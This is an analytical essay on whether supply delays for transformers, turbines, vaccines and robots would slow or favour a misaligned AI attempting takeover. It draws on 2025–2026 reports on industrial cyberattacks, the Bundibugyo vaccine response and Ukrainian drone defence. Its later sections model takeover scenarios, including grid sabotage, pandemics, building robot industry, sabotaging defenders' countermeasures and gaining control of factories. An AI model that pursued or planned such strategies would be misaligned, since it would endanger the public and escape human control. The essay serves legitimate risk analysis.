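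The manufacturers' order books support this. By July 2026, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had another 69 gigawatts on order, and Mitsubishi had 35 in large turbines alone (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). The three backlogs total 220 gigawatts, more than twice what buyers ordered worldwide in 2025. *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (S&P Global, 2026) also gives a delivery time of five years.

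Buyers spend most of those five years waiting in a queue, as they do for transformers. They ordered 846 gas turbines in 2025, up from 399 the year before, partly because of AI data centers. These data centers compete for the same equipment, so AI is currently slowing this physical defense. Manufacturers cannot expand quickly because they need more castings, factory space and skilled workers. Noble warns that bringing in new suppliers too fast could lower the quality of critical parts and shorten their working lives.

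Switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that control and protect electrical equipment, arrives sooner. Wood Mackenzie found that the average wait in the United States was 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, down from 47 the quarter before. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* cites the consulting firm Rystad's finding that waits are still longer than before 2020, although some may have passed their peak.

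A blackout may also end before a new turbine arrives, because owners can often repair a damaged turbine and other power stations may have capacity to spare. Some gas turbines are mounted on trailers. In 2023 the US government gave Ukraine one that could supply at least 100,000 homes. Like a spare transformer, a mobile turbine helps only if somebody already owns it, and it produces a small fraction of a large power station's output.

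### Protecting slow machines quickly

An attacker who wants to damage a turbine remotely usually has to reach its control software first. Although the turbine takes five years to replace, defenders can protect it in minutes or hours by disconnecting its controller from the internet or operating it by hand. Monitoring software can also catch an intruder before any damage occurs. This is the best argument against a sharp divide between fast software defense and slow physical defense.

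In August 2018 a computer virus stopped many of the machines in TSMC's chip factories. About 80% of them were working again within two days and the rest a day later, because the virus had disrupted the software without damaging the equipment.

In July 2026, attackers hit American water companies on a larger scale. They changed the passwords and network addresses of controllers and locked out the operators. Over 100 systems exposed to the internet came under attack that month (Paganini, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, 2026). Some places lost water pressure and others had flooding. CISA (2026) reported that some communities had to boil their water. The attacks affected at least 12 states but did not cause widespread disruption of the water supply (ABC News, *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say*, 2026).

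Workers in Braham, Minnesota, noticed that a well was malfunctioning. They isolated the controls, restored a backup and restarted the plant within 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). Residents never lost their water, because the town's water tower usually holds enough for two days. Electricity grids allow much less time for repairs, since supply has to match demand almost from second to second.

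Many of the controllers in these attacks were connected directly to the internet, and the agencies' first advice was to disconnect them, so patches would not have been the main remedy. An operator can disconnect a 20-year-old controller as easily as a new one, even if its manufacturer no longer exists.

Monitoring also worked on December 29, 2025, when attackers tried to destroy the data at a Polish power plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. Security software blocked the attack and the heating stayed on, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. Monitoring had not prevented the break-in, and the attackers had already been inside the plant's network for a long time. On the same day, the attackers cut off remote control of more than 30 wind and solar farms, but the farms kept producing electricity.

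### What AI has changed so far

AI has begun to help attackers prepare for this kind of sabotage. In August 2026 US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to write programs for breaking into Siemens controllers (Greig 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The agencies thought the attackers were still gathering information and building tools for later use, and said AI had greatly reduced the time and expertise needed to write such programs. Old industrial equipment was safer partly because few people knew how to attack it, and AI removes some of that protection.

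The most recent official warning is the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), from December 5. Since at least October, attackers have used AI in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. "Super intelligence" in the title refers to AI in general, not specifically to superhuman AI, because a presidential order now requires federal agencies to use that term for all AI (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). One of the attackers' automated hacking tools, ARTEX, has chipmakers, energy companies and other manufacturers among its targets.

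In the attacks the FBI describes, people use AI as a tool to break in and steal data. None of these attacks is an attempt to wreck machinery or the work of a misaligned AI. But an AI trying to wreck machinery would have to break in first, so the speed of these attacks matters. The FBI advises organizations to let their systems cut off a suspected intruder automatically and have staff review the decision afterward.

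That advice suits an office better than a power station. A false alarm in an office might lock an employee out for an hour, but automatically disconnecting a controller could stop a turbine or leave a chemical process unsupervised. Plants can reduce this risk by automatically cutting the link between the office network and the controllers while the controllers keep running. They have to set up the two networks to allow this beforehand, and some plants need data from the office to operate normally.

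### Where quick protection falls short

Operators cannot disconnect a device they don't know about. CISA found that some controllers had unrecorded cellular modems installed by a supplier. Greig quotes Brian Proctor, who heads a company that tests industrial security, as saying that most owners of exposed controllers are unaware of the problem because an outside supplier created it. Small towns often have no security staff to look for these connections. Former CISA director Jen Easterly has called for at least $3 billion in federal grants for state and local cybersecurity, partly to replace old controls at water works and prepare the plants for manual operation.

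Isolation can also fail. The FBI and EPA list private mobile networks as one way to keep controllers off the public internet. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) announced that the December attackers had struck a second Polish heat and power plant, using a private mobile network as part of their route. The investigation took more than three months, during which other plants with similar networks were exposed. AI might have shortened it, since much of this work consists of reading records.

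Manual operation is quick to start but hard to keep up. In Plymouth, Minnesota, officials took two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations off the cellular network and ran them by hand. If each visit took half an hour, including the drive, one worker would need eight hours to visit all 16 sites. A town can manage this for a few days with extra staff, and neighboring towns can do the same without competing for spare parts, but it becomes much harder after several weeks. Some modern processes are also too fast or complicated for people to control by hand.

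The most serious limit is damage that remains after the intruder has gone. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* warns that some industrial devices can be permanently damaged if they install new software without checking that it is genuine. Operators must then replace the devices, which is quick only if they have spares. In December 2015, an attack cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it by hand within about six hours, but the attackers had ruined equipment at several substations, and the control centers were still not working normally more than two months later.

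Damage to large machines is rarer. In 2014, the German government's cybersecurity agency reported that an attack on a steelworks had prevented a blast furnace from shutting down properly and caused massive damage. Lohn notes that many people regard the effects of cyberattacks as historically small and reversible. That record comes from human attackers, many of whom wanted money or information, or feared retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises the possibility that AI could enable a cyberweapon capable of suddenly destroying a country's critical infrastructure. Disconnecting the controllers after such an attack would not repair any turbines it had destroyed.

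Isolation protects a plant only from outside attackers. If the owners let a misaligned AI run the equipment, it stays in control even after the plant is cut off from the internet. The FBI recommends requiring human approval before AI tools that read emails, invoices or other outside material can change system settings. It is worried about attackers who hide instructions in that material, but the restriction would also limit an AI with goals of its own. Software can't switch off mechanical safety devices, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, but a plant that lacks them may have to wait for its next planned shutdown to install them.

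## Developing and delivering a vaccine

Scientists may need only days to design a vaccine against a new virus, but testing it takes months, and vaccinating most of the world takes longer still. By contrast, operators can often protect a turbine within minutes by disconnecting it. The delay in vaccinating people is one reason Amodei worries about biology, though respirators and clean air can slow the spread in the meantime.

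### From a genetic sequence to an injection

Vaccine development starts with the virus's genetic sequence, which a laboratory can read from a patient's sample within a day or so. Designers then choose a part of the virus, usually a surface protein, for the immune system to learn to recognize. Most of the work after that is physical. Technicians make a small batch of the vaccine, and researchers test it in cells and animals.

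If the results are good, researchers give the vaccine to a few dozen healthy volunteers in a Phase 1 trial to look for side effects and measure their immune response. Phase 2 trials include more people and often compare doses. A Phase 3 trial, or efficacy trial, tests whether vaccinated people fall ill less often than others. A regulator reviews the evidence, factories make the vaccine in bulk, and health workers give it to people.

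These stages often take ten years or more when done one after another. In an emergency, developers combine some stages and start mass production before they know whether the vaccine works. They also reuse technology from earlier vaccines. For example, Oxford University's vaccines against Covid-19 and Bundibugyo virus use the same harmless carrier virus to deliver different genetic instructions, so a factory can use most of the same process for both.

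### Covid-19

The table shows how long each step took for Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine.

| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the virus's sequence | January 11, 2020 | |
| Moderna settles on a design | January 13 | 2 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | March 16 | 63 |
| Efficacy trial begins | July 27 | 133 |
| US regulator authorizes the vaccine | December 18 | 144 |

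The design took 36 hours, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), partly because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses. The whole process took 342 days, so an AI that produced the same design instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. The regulator's final review was also short, with authorization granted 18 days after Moderna applied on November 30.

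Delivery took almost as long as development. Manufacturers had built production lines during the trials, largely with government money. Even so, it took until early November 2021 for half of the world's people to receive a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine, more than ten months after the United States authorized Moderna's. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and in low-income countries fewer than one person in ten had received a dose by the end of 2021.

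### Why efficacy trials need time and infections

Researchers can't tell whether a vaccine prevents a disease until some of the people in the trial catch it. Moderna's trial had about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. By late November 2020, 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with Covid-19, compared with 11 in the vaccine group. Because the groups were the same size, the efficacy was

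1 − 11/185 ≈ 94%

More than 99% of the volunteers had not fallen ill, whichever injection they received. The result depended on the 196 who had.

The rarer the disease is among the volunteers, the more of them a trial needs. Suppose that it needs *C* cases, that a share *r* of unvaccinated people will fall ill during the trial, and that the vaccine has efficacy *E*. With two groups of equal size, the number of volunteers needed is

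2*C* / (*r* × (2 − *E*))

A trial of a vaccine with 80% efficacy needs about 4,200 volunteers to record 50 cases if 2% of unvaccinated people fall ill during the trial, and about 42,000 if only 0.2% do.

For Ebola, researchers raise *r* with ring vaccination. They find a person with a confirmed infection and recruit a "ring" of that person's contacts, who are much more likely than average to catch the disease. In a 2015 trial in Guinea, some rings received the vaccine immediately and others three weeks later. Some contacts were already infected when they joined, so the researchers counted only cases that began at least ten days after a ring entered the trial. They found 16 in the delayed rings and none among people vaccinated immediately. The vaccine, now called Ervebo, became the first licensed against Ebola.

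A trial can also start too late, because controlling an outbreak makes it harder to find out whether a vaccine works. Researchers in Liberia planned to enroll about 28,000 people but stopped at 1,500 because the epidemic there was ending.

If an engineered virus spread very quickly, researchers would have enough cases within weeks, so the wait for infections would be a smaller part of the delay. They would still have to set up the trial and give volunteers' bodies time to respond to the vaccine. Moderna's volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only cases that began at least two weeks after the second dose.

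To avoid waiting for infections, researchers could deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, but this is hard to justify for a disease that kills about half of its confirmed patients. Regulators can also accept a strong immune response as evidence of protection, if earlier trials have shown which response predicts it. Moderna's updated vaccine against the Omicron variant of Covid-19 took nine weeks from the change of strain to approval, according to CEPI. But regulators have no earlier trials to rely on for a virus that nobody has vaccinated against before.

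### What the 100 Days Mission counts

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is one of the main backers of the 100 Days Mission. The mission aims to develop safe, effective and accessible vaccines, tests and treatments within 100 days of a pandemic threat. CEPI's target is for a vaccine to be ready by then for first authorization and large-scale manufacture. The 100 days therefore don't include most of the time needed to vaccinate people.

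They also leave out the time before the count starts. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks progress toward the goal, counted from the day the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency (IPPS, *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus*, 2026). In West Africa's Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, the first case came about three months before anyone reported the disease to WHO, and the declaration took another 138 days, so the count would have started about seven and a half months into the epidemic.

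Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine on December 2, 2020, 307 days after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30. Cutting this to 100 days would leave little time for an efficacy trial. Regulators would probably first authorize a vaccine that met the target based on immune responses, or on a very quick trial in a large outbreak.

### The Bundibugyo outbreak

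The 100 Days Mission faced a real emergency in 2026, when Bundibugyo virus appeared in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Bundibugyo is one of four viruses known to cause Ebola disease in people, and there was no approved vaccine against it. Scientists had identified it in 2007, but it had caused only two known outbreaks before 2026, so vaccine developers had concentrated on a more common relative, Zaire ebolavirus.

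| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About May 5 | 0 | WHO receives the first report |
| May 15 | 10 | The DRC declares an outbreak |
| May 17 | 12 | WHO declares an international emergency |
| About May 31 | 26 | CEPI has issued its first vaccine contracts |
| About July 24 | 80 | First volunteer receives Oxford's new vaccine |
| July 31 | 87 | WHO's advisers meet and back a trial of Ervebo |
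| August 25 | 112 | Day 100 of the mission's clock |
| October 23 | 171 | The Tumaini efficacy trial begins with Ervebo |
| November 2 | 181 | Developers learn that WHO's advisers have recommended two new vaccines for the trial |
| November 30 | 209 | Oxford's vaccine enters the trial |

The early dates are calculated from day counts in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, by Lurie and Kelland (2026), who both work for CEPI. They point out that the emergency declaration came 12 days after the first report to WHO, and that the first human doses followed in less than half the time they took in the West African epidemic. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, reports in *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* that WHO had expected potential vaccines to be ready for trials in six to nine months.

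The outbreak still grew faster than the response. The DRC had 4,665 confirmed cases by August 12, according to allAfrica's *DRC Gets 70,000 Ervebo Vaccine Doses As Bundibugyo Outbreak Worsens* (2026). By October 20, three days before the efficacy trial began, there were 9,704 cases, including 4,687 deaths, according to Xinhua's *Major Ebola vaccine trial begins in DR Congo as outbreak continues* (2026). By November 30, the DRC had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

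These totals average about 73 new confirmed cases a day between August and October, and about 58 a day after that. The outbreak was no longer doubling at a steady rate, although a shortage of testing could also have held down the count. At this pace, a month's delay means roughly 2,000 more cases, whereas in an outbreak that doubled every five days it would multiply the number of cases by 64. Ebola spreads much more slowly than the airborne diseases that worry people most because it requires direct contact with body fluids.

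### Where the 209 days went

Oxford's vaccine reached an efficacy trial 209 days after the first report of the outbreak, and very little of that time was spent on design. Researchers had already worked on this family of viruses, so they had designs for the relevant proteins, blood samples from survivors and some early versions of vaccines.

Once it had the necessary materials, the Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials. It made more without waiting for the trial results, and by July 23, around the time of the first injection, it had about 620,000 doses in stock, according to Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026).

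The 68 days between the emergency declaration and the first injection included about two weeks to arrange contracts and two weeks to make the vaccine substance. That leaves about 40 days for obtaining materials, filling vials, testing the vaccine in animals and getting permission for the first human trial. Some of these tasks overlapped, so nobody can assign every day to a single cause. CEPI says one obstacle was a shortage of laboratories able to run the animal tests. Another was that cross-border agreements and transport delayed the samples needed to measure immune responses.

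The other 129 days, about 62% of the total, came after the first injection. Hundreds of thousands of doses were in storage throughout. WHO's advisers recommended the vaccine for the efficacy trial 101 days after the first injection, based on results from animals and from the first volunteers, whose immune systems needed time to respond. Approval by the DRC's regulator and final preparations took the last 28 days.

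Phase 1 explains only part of the 129 days, because the vaccine had no efficacy trial to join until October. On August 25, CEPI reported that the organizers were still writing the trial's protocol, assembling the group that would run it and planning their applications for approval. On October 13, the trial still needed ethical and regulatory approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). It began ten days later. The final approval therefore seems to have been fast, and preparing the trial seems to have taken longer.

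Lurie and Kelland wrote in August that CEPI also needed $128 million more in emergency funding to keep its vaccine program on track, and that late-stage trials would otherwise face "life-threatening delays".

### What an existing vaccine could and could not save

Ervebo is the clearest evidence that design and production were not the main obstacles. It already had a license for use against Zaire ebolavirus, a record of safe use and a global stockpile, yet a trial of it did not begin until day 171, only 38 days before Oxford's new vaccine joined the trial.

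At first, experts doubted that Ervebo would help. The advisers who choose vaccines for trials did not give it priority in May. In early June, IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* described the evidence that it protected against related viruses as "limited and inconclusive", and another WHO advisory group recommended against using it outside research. The trial advisers changed their minds after meeting on July 31, because new data suggested that it might offer some protection.

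By then, 87 days had passed since the first report. The trial took another 84 days to start, although the first shipment of Ervebo had reached the DRC by August 25. Even without knowing when the outbreak would occur, laboratories could have studied beforehand whether Ervebo produces antibodies that recognize Bundibugyo virus, and researchers could have prepared most of a trial protocol.

The DRC planned to use the vaccine without waiting for the trial. Of the 70,000 doses in its first allocation, 20,000 were for the trial and 50,000 for health workers and others on the front line. This was a reasonable gamble, since these people faced a high risk and Ervebo's side effects were well known. But nobody yet knows whether the vaccine works against Bundibugyo, and a health worker who wrongly felt protected might take more risks.

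Giving people a completely new vaccine without an efficacy trial is a bigger gamble. In the 1960s, an experimental vaccine against a common respiratory virus, RSV, made infants more seriously ill when they later caught the virus, and two died. If an engineered disease had been killing a large part of the population, governments might have decided that waiting was more dangerous. They could then have started using a vaccine like Oxford's around day 80, as soon as the first volunteers had shown no immediate harm. The 620,000 doses would have covered health workers and many contacts of patients, but only about half a percent of the DRC's population.

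### Waiting for the results

The Tumaini trial measures whether vaccinating patients' contacts protects them from severe disease or death, according to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026). It can test several vaccines, so a new candidate doesn't need its own trial. Moderna's vaccine should join the trial soon, and doses are already in the DRC.

Sharing a trial saves preparation time, but the vaccines also have to share the supply of eligible contacts. Each vaccine needs enough infections for a reliable comparison, so adding a second and third could delay every vaccine's results unless the organizers recruit faster. Twelve days after the trial began, only four rings were in place and several more were in preparation, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* (2026). WHO expects results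 in early 2027, and January 1 will be day 229 of the mission's clock.

Trials of treatments can move faster than vaccine trials. They need far fewer people, because every patient already has the disease, while most people in a vaccine trial never catch it. Doctors also usually know within a month whether a patient has survived. One treatment trial, called PARTNERS, is testing an antibody and an antiviral drug. It enrolled its 200th patient 14 weeks after the DRC declared the outbreak, and IPPS says no randomized trial of Ebola treatments has ever started or recruited faster.

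### What AI could shorten

AI has made the fastest part of vaccine development even faster. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets.

Such designs can be useful even if most of them fail, because a laboratory can test many at once. If each design had an independent 10% chance of binding, to take an invented figure, the probability that at least one of 20 would bind is

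1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A protein that binds to a virus is more useful for a treatment or a diagnostic test than for a vaccine, which has to make the body produce its own antibodies. The protein may also bind without stopping an infection, or cause side effects. Researchers would have to test for both problems in animals and people.

In 2020, Moderna gave its Covid-19 vaccine to the first volunteer 76 days after WHO received the first report of the outbreak. In 2026, it took about 90 days to reach the same point with its Bundibugyo vaccine, even though AI had improved enormously in between. The Covid-19 vaccine had more funding, and researchers knew more about how to make coronavirus vaccines with Moderna's technology. One rough comparison can't show that AI made no difference, but better AI didn't make up for weaker preparation.

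Oxford, by contrast, became faster. It took 114 days from the first report to vaccinate its first volunteer against Covid-19, and 80 days for Bundibugyo. Lurie and Kelland attribute part of the Serum Institute's speed to CEPI's earlier investment in the technology and its long-standing partnerships, and their explanation does not include AI.

Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) notes that major gains from AI have come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics, because biology depends on work in real laboratories. AI systems that plan experiments and operate robots could speed up some of that work, but they could not make an animal or a volunteer develop immunity any sooner. Hebenstreit and colleagues distinguish this biological waiting from other laboratory work.

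AI could help more with preparing trials, the stage where much of the Bundibugyo delay arose. It could draft a protocol in a day, adapt it to local rules, translate consent forms and prepare applications to several regulators at once. It could also forecast where new cases will appear, so that trial teams are already nearby. If such help had halved the 84 days between the advisers' meeting and the first vaccination, the Ervebo trial would have started on September 11, and its results might have come six weeks earlier.

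How much of this is realistic depends on what filled those 84 days. AI can write an application in minutes, but an ethics committee still has to meet, and organizations with different interests have to agree on who is responsible if a volunteer is harmed. Trial staff also have to train, travel through areas with armed conflict and persuade frightened families to take part. A committee might work faster with an AI that checked documents for errors, if its members trusted it. If a misaligned AI had caused the outbreak, they would have good reason to distrust it.

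Finding out which immune responses protect people might save the most time. If AI could predict this reliably from animal tests and data on related viruses, regulators might authorize a vaccine without waiting for trial participants to become infected. Such predictions would be hard to check without the efficacy trials they are supposed to replace, so regulators would probably want to see them succeed for several known diseases first. Researchers can start testing them now, using stored blood samples from past trials.

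Even with faster approval, health workers would still have to vaccinate people. Lurie and Kelland wrote in August that the systems for finding cases and tracing contacts in the DRC were far too weak to support an effective rollout. By then the outbreak had reached 54 health zones in six provinces, and insecurity and frequent travel made it harder to control. Ring vaccination targets the contacts of each patient, so 620,000 doses do little good if health workers can't find those people.

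In a pandemic, health workers would have to vaccinate nearly everyone. At the peak of the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, in mid-2021, they gave about 40 million doses a day worldwide. At that rate, it would take 200 days to give one dose to each of the world's 8 billion people, even if enough doses were ready on the first day.

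## Whether the same delays hold up an attacker

The long waits for transformers, turbines and vaccines help a misaligned AI only if it can act with less delay. Anything an AI does outside a computer also takes time, because it has to obtain materials, machines, and people or robots to do the work. This objection to the pessimistic view is the hardest to answer, and its strength depends on how much the attacker has to make.

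| Harm | What the attacker waits for | What the defenders wait for | Side the delay favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying equipment | Access to the target | New equipment | Attacker |
| Releasing something that spreads by itself | Preparation before the release | Protection for whole populations | Defenders before the release, attacker afterward |
| Building factories, robots or weapons | Construction, machines and parts | Much the same things | Defenders, if they still control most of industry |

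An attack can ruin a transformer in minutes, and replacing it may take two or three years. The attacker may spend months gaining access, which gives defenders a chance to catch it, but it does not have to build anything as large as what it destroys. If an attacker needed six months to prepare each attack and a replacement took 30 months, it could strike five times before the first replacement arrived, unless defenders found a way to keep it out.

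With a disease, the attacker does all of its physical work before the release. Delay during that period helps the defenders, because the attacker needs suppliers and helpers, any of whom might become suspicious. After the release, the disease spreads by itself, so delay helps the attacker. However, the attacker can no longer control whom the disease kills, which matters to an AI that still needs human workers.

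### How fast could an AI build its own industry?

An AI that wanted an army, or to do without people, would need a great many robots. Factories made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how quickly production could grow if robots became able to do most manual work.

A robot factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries, though converting a car plant there might take 6 to 10 months. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes for the joints. Even if the entire current supply went to humanoid robots, it would be enough for only about 500,000 a year.

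If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. In AI 2027, factories are making 12 million robots a year two years earlier, although not all of those are humanoids. A superintelligent AI might do better than Denain and Rivière estimate, because they assume that human engineers and managers are in charge and mostly leave out robots that build more robots.

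Building factories has taken time even for wartime governments. When the United States mobilized for the Second World War, its fighter plane production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. But building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing still took four years.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider what happens when robots build robots. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Once robots replace the workers, the robots and their factories could double about once a year with today's physical technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks, as some living things already do.

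AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure using the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. New machines now need workers to run them, and the number of workers grows slowly. If machines can do all the work, the economy can make more of everything it needs to expand. The essay finds that physical output would then double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now.

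Industrial output that doubled every year would transform the world, but an attacker that started small would still need years to catch up. An AI whose industry produced a thousandth of the world's output would need about ten years to match today's total. If it controlled a tenth of world industry, it would need a little over three years.

An attacker might not have to match the whole world. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses why an economy twice the size of its rival could gain the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

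An AI could save most of this time by getting people to hand over existing factories, as it does in AI 2027. Long construction times protect people from an AI that has to build everything itself, but they offer much less protection if governments and companies have already put AI in charge of industry and armies.

### Drones in Ukraine

Production of some physical products can grow quickly. Denain and Rivière expect drone production to grow sooner than humanoid production because drones do not need purpose-built factories. In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million drones a year of the kind a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Output grew about 900-fold in three years, doubling roughly every four months.

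Defenses against drones have improved quickly too. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that fly into their targets and explode. Ukraine could not afford to shoot them all down with missiles, so its companies developed small interceptor drones. By early 2026 they were making up to 1,000 a day, according to Just Security. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) gives a price of about $2,000 to $2,500 for a leading model. It cites The Economist's finding that interceptors shot down 70% of the record 1,704 Shaheds destroyed in January.

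In some months of fall 2025, almost 19% of Russian drones reached their targets. By March 2026 the share had fallen to 8%, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's Air Defenses World Class and Improving*. Russia then began launching large numbers of jet-powered Shaheds, which fly too high and fast for most interceptors.

| 2026 | Jet-powered drones |
|---|---|
| June | Russia launches about 350 |
| July | Russia launches about 1,500 |
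| Summer | Ukraine intercepts 50–60% |
| October | Ukraine intercepts 66% |
| November 22–28 | Ukraine intercepts 77.4% of 1,126 |

The launch figures for June and July come from *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). The rest come from *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026), which relies partly on the Ukrainian General Staff. The November rate covers a single week, and the rate varies from one attack to the next. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that some units had already reached about 80% in October.

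Ukraine therefore regained much of its lost interception rate in about five months. Organizations took longer, an average of 263 days, to fix the flaw in Cisco's network devices. At the start of October, manufacturers had said it could take up to six months to build enough new interceptors and train pilots to fly them, according to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026). The interception rate rose sooner than this estimate suggests, although Ukraine also uses aircraft and other weapons against the jets.

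Engineers can improve an interceptor quickly because it is cheap enough to lose and Russia's constant attacks show whether it works. Vaccine developers have to wait for volunteers' bodies to respond, and nobody can afford to wreck a hundred large transformers to see which design is toughest. Even in Ukraine, expensive defenses take longer to expand, and the country is short of missiles that can stop ballistic ones.

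Faster adaptation did not make Ukraine safe. If the summer interception rate already applied in June, between 140 and 175 jet-powered drones got through that month. In a single week in November, 255 got through, because Russia was launching so many more. Russia had also begun using a new low-cost cruise missile, the Filin, before Ukraine's defenses had caught up with the jet-powered drones.

*Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) describes the war as becoming a contest over reaction time. Starting late is a disadvantage in such a contest, and Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the jets. Ukraine's defenses also depend on things it can't make quickly. Euronews notes that recent restrictions on American satellite services exposed how much Ukraine relies on US technology.

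If a misaligned AI fought with cheap drones, defenders could adapt within months unless the first attacks defeated them. The AI would adapt too, perhaps faster than Russia has.

### How much does a six-month lead matter?

If a takeover requires a lot of construction, it matters less whether the defenders' AI is a little behind. This is why Davidson thinks a six-month delay "seems fine", whereas Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too large a lead.

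The formula for the exposure window shows when each of them would be right. The table compares defenders who start when the attacker does with defenders who start six months later because their AI is behind. In both cases, the defenses are assumed to take 36 months to build.

| Time the takeover needs | Window if both start together | Window if defenders start six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 48 months | None | None |
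| 39 months | None | 3 months |
| 1 month | 35 months | 41 months |

The six-month lag changes the outcome only in the middle row, where attack and defense take about equally long. In the top row the defenders finish in time despite the lag, and in the bottom row they would be much too late even without it. A short lag may therefore matter little, as Davidson says, but this is reassuring only if the takeover is slow. An AI that can win through a quick attack is dangerous even with no lead, unless the defenses are already in place.

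Kokotajlo also worries that the leading AI might think of a strategy that the defenders' AI had missed, or find a way to sabotage the defenders' countermeasures. Either could speed up the attack or slow down the defense, which would move the contest to a lower row of the table. Davidson's argument is strongest when defenders know what to build and can check that it works.

The disagreement affects how governments should organize AI development. If a company with trustworthy AI can protect the world even when it is somewhat behind, other companies getting alignment wrong is less disastrous. Davidson takes this as a reason not to merge all advanced AI development into one project. Kokotajlo also worries about relying on a single dominant AI, but he wants countries to regulate development together. He thinks joint regulation could work even if attack generally beats defense, as he believes it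 does with AI.

### The AI needs power and chips too

An AI stops running when its computers lose power, unlike a terrorist, who can survive a blackout. The most capable models need large data centers with a great deal of electricity and cooling. Lohn points out that they also need expensive chips, and that one company dominates the supply of these chips and another dominates their manufacturing. Power is the more urgent need, because existing chips can run for years, but backup generators eventually run out of fuel.

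Electrical transformers are in short supply, and AI data centers compete with power companies for the same production slots. ESS News reports that waits for transformers now determine the schedules of power projects across the United States. An AI that destroyed many transformers would also lengthen the wait for its own data centers.

But the AI might not depend on the grid it attacks. Developers of large data centers are increasingly generating their own power on site because they don't want to wait for a grid connection. An AI running in such a data center would be less vulnerable to grid damage, though it would still need fuel, spare parts and somebody to make repairs. It could also keep copies of itself in several countries and attack the grid in only one. If future AI needs fewer chips, it could run on much less power. An AI's need for electricity is therefore a better reason to doubt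 that it would wreck every grid in the world than to doubt that it would wreck one.

Killing everyone would require far more independence. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR defined self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as AI that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and to repair one another. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy itself.

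Cotra thinks AI could be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will be within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about what is holding robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is their limited intelligence, so better AI would make existing robot bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, because robot hands are clumsy and a machine that breaks down every week is not worth owning. He recalls seeing small delivery robots on a university campus six years earlier. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough, yet they still have not spread everywhere.

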